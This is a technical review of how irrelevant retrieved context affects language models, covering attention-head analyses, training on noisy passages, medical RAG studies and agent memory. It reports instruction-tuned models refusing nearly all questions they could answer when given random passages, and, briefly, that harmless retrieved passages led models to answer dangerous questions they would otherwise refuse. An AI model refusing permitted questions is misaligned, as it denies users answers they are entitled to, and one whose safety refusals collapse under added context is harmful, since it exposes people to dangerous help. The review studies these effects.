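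The researchers traced the effect through the network in stages, starting at the token "Germany", where the MLPs add facts associated with the country. An irrelevant sentence had virtually no effect on how strongly the MLPs' output favoured words linked to the right subject over words linked to another one. The model also still relied on this part of the network. Cancelling the early MLP output at the subject lowered the right answer's logit by 3.1 to 5.5 without context, and by nearly as much with an irrelevant sentence. The MLPs also added associated words at the token "Computers".

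Some heads then copy words from the irrelevant sentence to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. To confirm this, the researchers changed the content a head read at one token while keeping its attention fixed, and the head's output moved towards the new word. But this copying did little harm by itself. Removing everything the main copying heads brought from the irrelevant sentence changed the correct answer's logit by less than 0.1 in each of the four models tested.

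Heads in the middle layers that attend to answers of the right kind also worked correctly. They put 19% to 27% of their attention on a correct answer in a suitable sentence and about 1% on unrelated text.

The irrelevant text nevertheless disrupts the middle layers. The researchers ran the model without the irrelevant sentence, recorded what all the attention heads in the middle third of the network added at the end of the prompt, and inserted those values into the run with the sentence. This restored 41% to 90% of the lost logit in four of the five models, but in Qwen2.5-7B it restored none of the loss from the long paragraph. Blocking the same heads from attending to the irrelevant text raised the logit by at most 0.17, apparently because the text had already altered the internal state that these heads work from.

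This repair makes the prediction more like one made without context, which helps when the context is useless but also removes some of the benefit of context that contains the answer. With a gold sentence in front, the same replacement removed 45% to 87% of that benefit in those four models and 33% in Qwen. (The paper's text doesn't give the Qwen figure.)

### Heads that contribute less to the right answer

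To find a narrower target, Kukreja and colleagues scored each head *h* by

*s*(*h*) = average of *a* × max(0, *d*₀ − *d*₁).

Here *a* is the share of attention that the head gives to the irrelevant text when attending from the end of the prompt, and *d*₀ and *d*₁ are the head's direct contributions to the right answer's logit without and with that text. A head scores highly if it attends to the irrelevant text and contributes less to the right answer when that text is present. The researchers call the top-scoring heads intrusion heads, and most of them are in the last third of the network.

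The score guarantees that these heads lose support for the right answer, at least on the examples used to choose them, so the source of the loss is more informative than the loss itself. Each head's output is the sum of what it reads from the irrelevant text and what it reads elsewhere. The part from the irrelevant text promoted words like "Computers" but hardly opposed "Berlin". Most of the loss was in the other part, where the heads drew less support for "Berlin" from the question itself. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the largest reduction was in what the heads read at the last token of the prompt.

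Attention weights add up to one, so attention to irrelevant text reduces attention to other tokens. In Llama, nearly all of that reduction fell on the marker at the start of the prompt, which holds no information about Germany. Competition for attention can explain losses when a gold passage sits among many others, but it can't be the whole explanation here.

Much of the loss in support for the right answer may come from putting any text before the question, whatever the text is about. When the researchers compared irrelevant text with neutral filler of the same length, rather than with no context, the copying remained, but much of the difference in support disappeared. The smaller difference fits the earlier finding that strings of random letters can change answers.

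Replacing the outputs of the 20 top-scoring intrusion heads with their outputs from a run without the irrelevant text restored 18% to 24% of the lost logit in Llama and Mistral, and 32% to 93% in Pythia and GPT-2 XL. Doing the same for random sets of 20 heads restored less than 5%. The intrusion heads therefore contribute to the loss, but they account for less than a quarter of it in Llama and Mistral.

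The intrusion heads also seem to be different from the heads that copy. None of Llama's top 20 intrusion heads is among the 36 copying heads that Niu and colleagues published for capital cities. This is weak evidence, because the expected overlap by chance is only 0.7 heads. But the two groups also differ in position, with 17 of the 20 intrusion heads in the last third of the network, compared with 3 of the 36 copying heads.

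### Repairing the answer

The researchers tested two repairs on four base models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The first replaces the whole internal state in a late layer at the end of the prompt with the state from a run without the distractors, and repeats this for every token the model generates. The second, masking, stops about ten intrusion heads from attending to the context, excluding any that also help find answers there. Masking also increases a head's attention to everything else, by a quarter if the head had given a fifth of its attention to the context.

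The tests used the arithmetic problems from GSM-DC and GSM-IC, HotpotQA questions with extra paragraphs, and biomedical questions from PubMedQA with extra abstracts. The table shows the percentage of lost accuracy that each repair recovered.

| Test | About 10 heads masked | 20 heads masked | Clean state restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3 | 28.8 | 96.7 |
| GSM-IC | 58.5 | 27.8 | 108.8 |
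| HotpotQA | 48.5 | 29.5 | 85.5 |
| PubMedQA | 63.3 | 35.9 | 99.3 |
| Average | 56.9 | 30.5 | 97.6 |

The 97.6% is less surprising given that, in Llama, the researchers replaced the state at layer 30 of 32, when the model has nearly finished computing its next token. The last two layers therefore receive an almost complete prediction from a run without the distractors. The result confirms that the frozen weights can still produce the right answer, but it gives little evidence of where the damage began. Replacing the state also isn't a practical defence, because a system that could identify the distractors could omit them from the prompt.

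Masking needs no second run, so developers could use it on any model whose internals they can access. The choice of heads matters, since masking all 20 top-scoring heads, including those that also find useful evidence, recovered only about half as much.

The recovery was uneven, though. With eight extra paragraphs on HotpotQA, Llama's accuracy fell from 68% to 18%, and masking brought it back to 47%. With four extra paragraphs, it fell to 44%, and masking didn't help. The accuracies without masking on HotpotQA and PubMedQA are all even percentages, so each may come from only 50 questions, in which case chance could move any one of them by several points. For PubMedQA, the paper's appendix gives a recovery of 45.3% instead of 63.3%, which would lower the overall average to about 52%.

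The mask also did almost nothing in the kind of test the researchers used to find the heads. On simple facts, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the right answer's logit in Llama by 1.45 and a paragraph lowered it by 1.88. Masking ten heads restored only 0.009 and 0.015 of those losses. Yet the mask raised Llama's accuracy on GSM-IC by 12 points. It may work well on longer problems for reasons that the analysis of "The capital of Germany is" doesn't capture.

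Real prompts often mix useful and useless passages, and the mask blocks both. When the context contained only a gold sentence, masking a separate set of 20 intrusion heads did little harm. But when an irrelevant passage came before the gold sentence, blocking those heads from all the context made the right answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Training a model on noisy passages, which the next section covers, doesn't require choosing heads.

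### Refusals in instruction-tuned models

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, studied larger and newer models: Gemma3-27B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B. They gave each model a question with a relevant passage, a topical distractor, a random passage or no passage, and compared the internal states at the last token of the prompt. In the instruction-tuned versions, relevant passages left the final state close to where it was without context, while random passages moved it furthest.

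The answers explain much of this pattern. The table shows what Gemma3-27B did on TriviaQA questions that it had answered correctly without a passage.

| Version | Passage | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Relevant | 92.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Base | Topical distractor | 79.5 | 15.8 | 4.7 |
| Base | Random | 89.4 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Instruction-tuned | Relevant | 90.4 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
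| Instruction-tuned | Topical distractor | 8.5 | 29.7 | 61.8 |
| Instruction-tuned | Random | 1.7 | 0.7 | 97.6 |

The base model did almost as well with a random passage as with a relevant one. The instruction-tuned model refused to answer nearly every question, though it had answered all of them without the passage. Its two larger losses are catastrophic by any definition, but refusing is a different failure from giving a wrong answer. The other two tuned models also lost most of their known answers on TriviaQA, scoring 39% and 34% with a random passage. These rates probably depend on the prompt, since telling a model to rely on the documents would encourage refusals. In *Sufficient Context*, an earlier Gemma model mostly gave wrong answers when its context was inadequate.

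Yeh and Li suggest that the tuned model recognises a random passage as uninformative and switches to refusing, but the measurements can't show that the shift in the internal state causes the refusal. The final state at the last token largely determines the next word, so a prompt that leads to "I don't know" will produce a different state from one that leads to an answer. This could also explain why relevant passages barely change the state on questions the model can already answer, since it is about to write the same answer with or without them.

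In Llama 4 Scout, the representations of prompts with random passages had separated from the others by layer 23. Those of prompts with relevant passages and prompts with topical distractors stayed mixed until about layer 35, and had not fully separated even in the final layer. This fits the repeated finding that irrelevant passages are harder to ignore when their topic is close to the question's.

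A single relevant passage prevented most of the refusals. When Gemma received one relevant passage and three random ones, it answered 87.7% of its known TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 90.4% for the relevant passage alone. Replacing the three random passages with topical distractors lowered accuracy to 82.6%. Random passages therefore harmed accuracy most when the prompt contained nothing useful, which is when a user most needs the model to answer from its pretrained knowledge.

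### Stored knowledge and the final answer

These experiments support the earlier distinction between forgetting and distraction. Llama, Mistral and the other small models still retrieved facts about the subject when an irrelevant sentence came first, and the base version of Gemma still contained the answers to questions on which the tuned version produced refusals. The stored knowledge survived, but the irrelevant text altered the internal state that produces the answer, so the answer could change.

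The prior can still help by giving the right answer a large lead. In Llama-3.1-8B, an unrelated paragraph reduced that lead by an average of 1.20 in natural-log probability, enough to overturn a right answer that was less than 3.3 times as likely as its closest rival. A short sentence reduced it enough to overturn a right answer that was less than 1.3 times as likely. An answer with a much larger lead would usually survive, which agrees with the theory that confident answers can withstand small errors, but the lead will shrink far more on some questions than on others.

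*The Intrusion Pathway* traces heads and layers in detail in base models with 8 billion weights or fewer, whereas people mostly use larger models trained to follow instructions. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, the heads ranked in nearly the same order as in the base model (a correlation of 0.92). But on the same simple facts, masking ten heads in that version raised the right answer's logit by 0.006 when the irrelevant text was a short sentence and lowered it by 0.017 when it was a paragraph. In models of 32 to 72 billion weights, the researchers tested only replacing the whole state, on GSM-IC, where it raised accuracy above the level without distractors. Nobody has shown that masking a few heads works at that size, and outside researchers can't test it on closed models such as GPT-5.5.

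## Frozen models compared with models trained on noisy context

Freezing a model's weights may do little to help if irrelevant text leaves its stored knowledge intact but changes how the model uses it. A proper test compares a frozen model with a further-trained copy of itself on the same prompts. Experiments that change only the input to a frozen model are also useful, because if the loss in performance varies widely while the weights stay the same, freezing can't be what keeps it small.

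### The same weights with two input formats

Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, reported an early case of a frozen model that ignored irrelevant text. They tested BERT-large, a Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words, by giving it passages taken from other questions of the same type with different answers. A question about one person's birthplace would usually get a passage about somebody else's, so many of these passages were closer to topical distractors than to random text. For "Interleukin 6 is a subclass of ___", the passage was about a shrine in Nagasaki, and BERT still answered "proteins" with the same probability as without the passage.

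Across all the questions, irrelevant passages lowered BERT's accuracy only from 30.5% to 30.0%, but this result depended on the input format. The researchers had given BERT the question and the passage as two separate texts, with a marker between them and a label on each token to show which text it belonged to. When they joined the question and the passage into a single text instead, accuracy fell by 12.4 points, or about 40% of the original score, even though the weights were the same.

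Petroni and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from next-sentence prediction, a BERT pretraining task that involves classifying whether the second of two texts followed the first in the original document. BERT classified only 10% to 14% of the irrelevant passages as belonging with the question, compared with roughly 90% of the passages from a search. The higher BERT scored a passage as belonging with the question, the more the passage changed the probability of the right answer. RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained without this task, was more vulnerable to irrelevant passages, and separating the texts helped it less.

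This explanation is plausible but unproven. The test removed the separation between the texts but did not change the pretraining task, and RoBERTa also differs from BERT in its training data. If the explanation is right, BERT resisted irrelevant text because its pretraining included a lot of it. Most later language models learn only to predict the next token, so BERT's result doesn't apply to them.

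Even in the better format, irrelevant passages made BERT lose some correct answers, but gains on other questions kept the average loss small. On T-REx, the largest group of questions, BERT answered 32.3% correctly without a passage. Irrelevant passages turned 3.7% of all answers from right to wrong and 3.3% from wrong to right. BERT therefore lost about 11% of the questions it had answered correctly, although its overall accuracy fell by only about 0.4 percentage points.

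### Worked examples can make a frozen model worse

The prompt also made a large difference for Llama-2-13B. Yoran and colleagues tested it on five question sets, with a few solved examples at the start of each prompt. In one version the examples had no passages, and in another each came with the top result from a Google search. The researchers then asked the real question with a random passage that the search had returned for a different question.

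When the examples in the prompt contained no passages, random passages lowered the model's scores by an average of 5.4 points from the no-context baseline. When the examples included the top search results, the loss was 15.2 points. The second prompt showed the model several useful passages and no useless ones, which Yoran and colleagues conclude led it to rely too heavily on irrelevant text. Including search results in the examples did not reliably help even when the passage given with the test question was also the top result.

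They repeated the test on Natural Questions with Llama-2-70B, which knew more of the answers. When the examples had no passages, it scored 38.4% without passages and 33.6% with random ones. It lost 4.8 points, while the 13B model lost 1.4 on the same questions, so knowing more answers didn't make the larger model more resistant to random passages.

The researchers also checked 240 cases in which the 13B model had been right without a passage and wrong with an irrelevant one. About 73% were real errors caused by the passage. On Natural Questions, the others were acceptable answers that the automatic scoring had rejected. These made up 22% of the cases with random passages and 34% of those with low-ranked search results. Automatic scoring probably inflates other counts of lost answers too, including many of those in earlier sections.

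### An entailment filter

Yoran and colleagues tried a safeguard that leaves the language model unchanged. The model answers each question twice, once with the passage and once without. A much smaller model, with 407 million weights, then estimates the probability that the passage entails the question and answer together, meaning that they follow from it. If that probability is at least 0.5, the system keeps the answer written with the passage. Otherwise it uses the answer written without it. This is a practical version of the gates described in the section on theory, with an entailment score in place of the unknown expected losses.

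The table gives Llama-2-13B's scores with examples that contain no passages. Questions in 2WikiMQA and Bamboogle require several facts. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions, such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift a black rhinoceros, and Fermi has questions that call for rough estimates.

| Questions | No passage | Top search result | Top result, filtered | Random passage | Random, filtered |
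|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
| 2WikiMQA | 32.0 | 56.0 | 39.9 | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 68.0 | 55.9 | 39.5 | 47.4 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 27.4 | 28.2 | 22.1 | 27.7 |

The filter restored the no-context score in every test with random passages. It also removed the harm from real search results on StrategyQA. This protection comes from the filter and the second answer rather than from the frozen weights.

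But the filter also rejects many useful passages. On 2WikiMQA, search raised the score by 24 points without the filter and by only 8 with it. Yoran and colleagues examined about 25 cases per dataset in which the filter gave a helpful passage a low score. In about half of them, the small model was wrong and the passage did entail the answer. In at least a third of the rest, the passage was useful without entailing the answer, because the language model combined it with information from its training.

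Generating two answers also takes more computing time. The filter does not protect against a misleading passage, since the statement "Jason Gerhardt plays Jason on General Hospital" entails the wrong answer. A filter that works before the model reads the passages also shortens the prompt, and Gao and colleagues found that this accounted for most of the gain from partial filtering.

### Training on about 1,000 mixed examples

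The alternative is to train the model on the kind of prompts it will get. Yoran and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B separately on three datasets, using 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, 500 from 2WikiMQA and 414 from StrategyQA. They split the multi-step questions into about 1,500 examples per dataset. Each example included the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage, with equal probability, and the target was always the correct output. Training took at most three and a half hours on one GPU.

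Two versions were also trained for comparison, one on the same questions without passages and one with only the top search results. The table shows how random passages affected each version.

| Questions | Untrained, no passage | Untrained, random | Trained without passages, no passage | Trained without passages, random | Trained on top results, random | Trained on the mixture, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
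| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 28.2 | 34.1 | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| 2WikiMQA | 32.0 | 27.0 | 42.2 | 40.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 58.4 | 69.8 | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.9 |

Given random passages, the model trained on the mixture scored within 0.6 points of the model trained and tested without passages. It also used good passages about as well as the model trained only on top results. It therefore nearly meets the definition of a retrieval-robust model given earlier.

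However, the comparison with the frozen model overstates what the noisy passages contributed. On 2WikiMQA, training on the mixture raised the score by 14.6 points when the model was given random passages. The version trained without any passages gained 13.4, so most of the improvement came from learning the task and its answer format. On Natural Questions, the irrelevant passages in training account for about half of a 5.6-point gain. Without the version trained on no passages as a control, the whole difference between the frozen and tuned models would have looked like robustness.

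The training also transferred imperfectly. Yoran and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA and tested it on Bamboogle. It scored lower than the untrained model when given the top search result (64.7 compared with 68.0) and higher when given random passages (43.6 compared with 39.5). Neither difference is very informative, because Bamboogle has only about 120 questions and the untrained model was given four worked examples while the trained one was given one. But developers who train on one kind of question shouldn't assume that the benefit extends to others.

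### Training on good passages only

Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison in *Assessing “Implicit” Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*. Their five open chat models were two versions of Llama 2 and three of Vicuna, a family built on Llama. The five datasets were AmbigQA (general knowledge), ePQA (Amazon products), Musique (questions requiring several facts), SciQ (school science) and TopioCQA (questions within a conversation). They trained on about 3,000 examples from each dataset and tested on 200. They scored answers by recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer.

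Each distractor came from the top ten results of a search, so most were on the question's topic. The researchers prompted the models to use their own knowledge if the context didn't help. They compared untuned models with copies trained only on gold passages and copies trained on mixtures in which 20% or 50% of the examples had distractors instead.

The table summarizes the results from training all of a model's weights, giving the average number of points lost to distractors over the five datasets. Each untuned model is compared with the same model without context, and each tuned model with a copy trained and tested without retrieval, which controls for learning the task.

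| Model | Untuned (calculated) | Tuned on gold only (calculated) | Tuned on half distractors (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 9.2 | 21.7 | 5.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 8.6 | 22.0 | 3.9 |
| Vicuna-33B | 5.9 | 22.2 | 3.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.5 | 21.2 | 5.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.5 | 18.6 | 4.5 |

Training on gold passages alone made the models two to four times as vulnerable to distractors, because they learned to expect the answer in the passage even when retrieval had failed to find it. On AmbigQA, this training lowered Llama-2-13B's score with distractors from 41.2 to 15.9, while its score with gold passages stayed at about 80. On ePQA, the same kind of training raised the score with gold passages from 51 to 81 and slightly raised the score with distractors.

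Training with distractors in half the examples prevented this damage. It roughly halved the loss seen in the untuned Vicuna models but made little difference in the Llama 2 models, where the changes are within the range of chance. It hardly hurt the models' reading of gold passages. Shen and colleagues conclude that on the easier datasets this training brings models close to their performance without retrieval. That's true of Vicuna-13B, which came within about a point on AmbigQA, ePQA and SciQ. Llama-2-13B matched its performance without retrieval on ePQA but was still almost seven points short on AmbigQA and SciQ.

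A frozen model is more robust to irrelevant context than a copy trained only on gold passages, but at best about as robust as a copy trained on a realistic mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages. Freezing avoids the harm caused by training on gold passages alone, but it doesn't make the original model any more robust.

Neither training study reports how the versions trained on mixed passages perform with no context, and Shen and colleagues don't report this for the gold-only versions either. Without these results, we can't tell whether some of the loss in the table comes from training weakening the model's stored knowledge rather than from distraction.

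### Similar knowledge but different losses

The untuned models' scores also show that how much a model knows from pretraining doesn't determine how well it keeps its answers when given distractors. On AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-33B scored nearly the same without context, 57.7 and 57.6, but with distractors GPT-3.5 fell to 41.9 and Vicuna only to 53.3. GPT-4 had the best score without context, 71.1, but fell to 52.5, a drop of more than a quarter. Both GPT models are versions from June 2023, so their scores don't describe current ones.

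The comparison isn't perfect, since the models may have differed in how they followed the instruction about unhelpful context. GPT-4 was also much more stable on TopiOCQA, where it lost less than two points.

### Training that leaves the original weights in place

Developers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheaper kind of training that blurs the line between frozen and trained models. It keeps the original weight matrix *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product is added to it. The layer then computes with

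*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

Deleting LoRA's added matrices, *A* and *B*, restores the original model exactly. Levine and colleagues list LoRA among the ways of using a frozen model, whereas Yoran and colleagues describe their training, which used a version of LoRA, as fine-tuning. Both descriptions are reasonable, but the model's answers come from the modified weights *W*′, so a model with LoRA attached doesn't count as frozen here.

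Shen and colleagues trained every model both ways on the same data, so their study helps separate the effect of preserved weights from other causes. The table shows AmbigQA scores with distractors after training on gold passages only.

| Model | Untuned | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 22.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 30.0 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Vicuna-33B | 53.3 | 20.2 | 53.3 |
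| Llama-2-7B | 33.5 | 11.0 | 8.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 41.2 | 15.9 | 40.5 |

Three of the models lost more than half of their original score even though LoRA left their existing weights unchanged. The other two models' scores with distractors hardly changed. Vicuna-33B's score matches its untuned score to two decimal places, which suggests that training barely altered the model's behaviour. Shen and colleagues attribute LoRA's better average to the smaller number of weights it trains. LoRA can limit the damage from poor training data by changing the model less, but keeping the old weights doesn't protect the answers if training the added matrices makes the model rely on every passage.

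### Adding new layers to a frozen model

Some systems bring in outside information through new layers instead of the prompt. Flamingo, the DeepMind image system mentioned at the start, inserts trained layers between the layers of a frozen language model. These layers use cross-attention, in which the vectors for the text draw information from a separate input, in this case images. A gate controls how much each new layer contributes:

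output = *h* + tanh(α) × *c*,

where *h* is the vector from the frozen model, *c* is what the new layer adds, and α is a number learned in training. Because α starts at 0 and tanh(0) = 0, the system begins with exactly the original model's behaviour and admits the new information gradually. Removing the gates from a version with 3 billion weights lowered its overall score from 70.7 to 66.5 and made training unstable.

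The eight-point loss from unfreezing the language model, reported earlier, can be attributed to unfreezing because the unfrozen version started from the same pretrained model and kept the same added layers and training data. However, the model needed the test images for its task, so the comparison gives no evidence about irrelevant input. The gate can't screen out individual irrelevant images either, because α is the same for every input once training ends. Any such selection has to happen in the cross-attention. Flamingo's developers also suspect that the language model's prior sometimes contributes to guesses that the image doesn't support.

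*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) describes RETRO, which uses similar layers for retrieved text. RETRO splits its input into chunks and retrieves several passages for each one. A separate encoder processes those passages, and the main model's vectors for the chunk guide what it extracts. The main model then uses chunked cross-attention to attend to every token of all the encoded passages at once.

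Developers could add layers like these to an existing model and train only those layers. Switching them off would restore the original predictions, just as removing the passages does in ordinary RAG, but the system would still need a way to detect when the passages are useless. Attention weights always add up to one, so such a layer reads from the passages even if all of them are irrelevant. It would have to learn to add little in such cases, and it could learn that only from training examples with irrelevant passages.

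Levine and colleagues argue more broadly for adding components around a frozen model. They trained a small network that reads each input and produces vectors to place in front of it, like a prompt written in numbers instead of words. The network adds about 0.3% to the number of weights and 1% to the running time. With it, a frozen model of 7 billion weights averaged 61.9 on a wide range of language tasks, compared with 61.6 for T0++, a fine-tuned model of 11 billion.

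That near-tie shows that freezing need not reduce performance much, but it can't isolate the effect of freezing. As Levine and colleagues acknowledge, the two models have different designs and sizes, and T0++'s pretraining covered 1.1 trillion tokens to the frozen model's 300 billion. These differences favour T0++, but the frozen model could read longer inputs. The test also didn't add irrelevant passages, so it didn't measure distraction.

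### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions

The training that turns a base model into a chat or reasoning model can change how much the model relies on its prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, compared versions of recent open models that share the same pretraining. They used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and measured how often a model gave the answer from its pretraining instead of the false one in the prompt.

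The direction of the effect differed between model families, and between versions within one family. The table shows results for Mistral's Ministral-3 family, as the percentage-point change in how often each model gave the true capital compared with the base model of the same size.

| Version | 3 billion weights | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | +56.5 | +45.3 | +22.3 |
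| Reasoning | −21.9 | −12.8 | −6.8 |

Further training mostly made Alibaba's Qwen3 models more likely to repeat the false statement. The share of answers naming the true capital fell by 26.2 points in the 14-billion-weight model but rose by 5.2 in the 8-billion-weight model. Results for individual kinds of fact differ even more than the averages over all six. When the question was who wrote a book, the share of true answers fell by 59.8 points in the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model after further training, but rose by 61.6 in the instruction-tuned Ministral model of the same size.

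These comparisons hold size and pretraining constant, so the differences must come from the later training. They don't show which part of that training was responsible, because the experiment didn't include the companies' training data. The prompts also lacked the conversation format that chat models are trained to use, and the models could write only ten tokens. The reasoning versions therefore couldn't reason before answering, and their results may not apply to normal use.

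Fouilhé and colleagues also inserted about 128 tokens of unrelated text on plant biology between the false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, an older base model, this raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. In the smallest base version of Ministral-3, it lowered the share by 38.8 percentage points, apparently because the added text diluted the false statement and the model relied more on its prior. The same irrelevant text can therefore weaken the prior's influence in one frozen model and strengthen it in another. The false statement was always present, so the test doesn't show what the irrelevant text would do alone.

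The wording of the question had a larger effect than any of this training. The further-trained Qwen3-14B never gave the true capital when the prompt used the question-and-answer format. It gave the true capital 95% of the time when the same false statement was followed by "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or a similar opening for another country.

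## Expert reviews and agents with memory

Most of the experiments so far use short questions with one right answer, and software scores the results. In practice, people also ask RAG systems for long answers that can be partly right, and some systems act on what they retrieve. To get closer to these uses, researchers have asked medical experts to check long answers and have tested agents that read notes from their own earlier tasks. The causes of errors are harder to identify in these more realistic studies, because distraction, false claims and missing evidence can all affect the same answer.

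### Medical answers checked by experts

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts examine how retrieval affects answers to 200 questions, half from real patients and half from practice material for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024, answered each question once with retrieval and once without, giving 800 answers. For each question, a retriever built for biomedical text supplied 16 passages from sources such as research articles, clinical guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia. The experts made 80,502 judgements about the passages, the models' citations and the answers.

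Each question had a reference answer, divided into the statements that a good answer must include. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one of these statements; sharing the question's topic was not enough. By this test, only 22% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage.

The models were also poor at picking out the relevant passages. Only 41% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant, and it cited 49% of the relevant ones available. For Llama, the figures were 43% and 28%. Both models did better than chance, since random choices would have been relevant about 22% of the time.

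The table shows how retrieval changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no factual error | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Individual statements that were correct | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every required statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Required statements included | −0.4 | −5.4 |

These losses are small and uncertain. In the largest, the share of GPT-4o's answers without a factual error fell from 68% to 62%, a difference of 12 answers out of 200, and another run could have given a different number. Two experts judging whether the same statements were correct agreed only moderately (0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, a single expert judged all four answers to each question, which makes the comparison between the answers fairer.

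Llama's statements were correct 93.8% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. The irrelevant passages may not have caused the lower accuracy, because questions for which the search finds nothing useful may be harder.

Comparing the same required statements with and without retrieval gives better evidence. When none of the 16 passages supported a statement, Llama included it 51.3% of the time without retrieval and 44.8% with it. GPT-4o's rate fell from 64.2% to 62.1%. These drops are close to a measure of distraction, since the passages didn't help with those statements, though some may have contradicted them. When a passage supported a statement and the model cited it, retrieval raised the rate by 6.4 points for Llama and 3.5 for GPT-4o. Completeness still fell overall because the passages supported only a third of the required statements.

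Some irrelevant passages changed how a model interpreted the question. One patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people. The search returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name, and Llama described the character. Another patient asked how long this year's flu usually lasts. Without retrieval, both models correctly gave the length of the illness, but with passages about past epidemics they gave the length of the flu season. The theory that a model infers its subject from the whole prompt predicts a similar error.

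Kim and colleagues also trained a filter on the experts' relevance labels to remove irrelevant passages. This test gives stronger evidence about cause because it changes the passages but not the questions. With 16 passages retrieved, the filter raised Llama's accuracy by about six points on two medical question sets and by two points on a third, but made almost no difference on the other two. On MedQA, one of the five sets, ordinary retrieval had left Llama slightly below its no-context baseline (66.0% compared with 67.2%), and the filter raised it to 72.0%.

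The paper's headline gain of 12 points on the MedMCQA dataset came from combining the filter with a rewritten search query, but ordinary retrieval with the same number of passages had already gained 9 points. The filter also needed its training. GPT-4o, asked to judge relevance without that training, found only 32% of the relevant passages, compared with 66% for the trained filter.

Retrieval can affect safety as well as accuracy. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) found that harmless passages can lead models to answer dangerous questions they would otherwise refuse. In later tests, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) found that the effect of on-topic passages varied by model, and that models behaved most safely with random passages.

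### Notes that agents write for themselves

Many agents keep a memory. After a task, the model writes about what happened, and software stores the text and adds it to the prompts for later tasks. The weights stay frozen, so this works like RAG with documents the model wrote itself. Some systems store full records of past tasks. Others have the model condense the records into general lessons and rewrite them as new tasks come in, a process called consolidation.

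In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested seven published memory frameworks, including Mem0, Letta and LangMem. They ran GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 5 on tasks involving phone and web apps, online shopping and simulated science experiments. Every framework scored lower after 400 steps than at its peak in at least one setting, by up to 50 points. This is weaker evidence of decline than it seems, because the peak is the highest of several noisy scores, so the final score would usually be lower even if performance hadn't changed.

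Comparisons against a no-memory baseline are more informative. On the shopping task, one framework raised the success rate from 20% to 64% with lessons from 8 past tasks, but with lessons from 128 tasks, the rate was 20% again. In another test, a coding agent managed its own memory while solving puzzles modelled on ARC-AGI, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The table shows the percentage of 50 puzzles that each model solved.

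| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek ended up doing worse than they did with no memory, GLM lost its whole gain, and Claude kept nearly half of its own. A difference of 10 points is only five puzzles, so the individual results are imprecise.

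The paper's most striking result concerns 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model repeatedly rewrote lessons based on correct solutions to those same puzzles, and its accuracy then fell from 100% to about 54%. (The abstract says that it "fails on 54%", but the detailed results show that 54% is the share it still solved.)

As with Pandey's known questions, selection accounts for some of this fall. In ten new runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten rounds. The fall of nearly 17 points between the first round and the tenth is a better estimate of the harm from repeated rewriting, because selection can't explain it.

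### More text or wrong text

A growing memory also makes the prompt longer, and an earlier section showed that length alone can lower accuracy. To test this explanation, Zhang, Lin and colleagues padded the prompt with unrelated puzzles that had no solutions. Increasing the padding from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by 2.2 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.6.

The padding only made the prompt longer, whereas a consolidated memory contains advice on how to solve the puzzle. The collapse after consolidation probably comes from the content of the lessons rather than the amount of text, because eight times as much padding caused a much smaller loss. Another comparison supports this. When GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions in one pass, it later solved 70.0% of the puzzles on average, but when it updated them one puzzle at a time, it solved 55.8%. The solutions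 were the same, so the difference came from how the model turned them into lessons.

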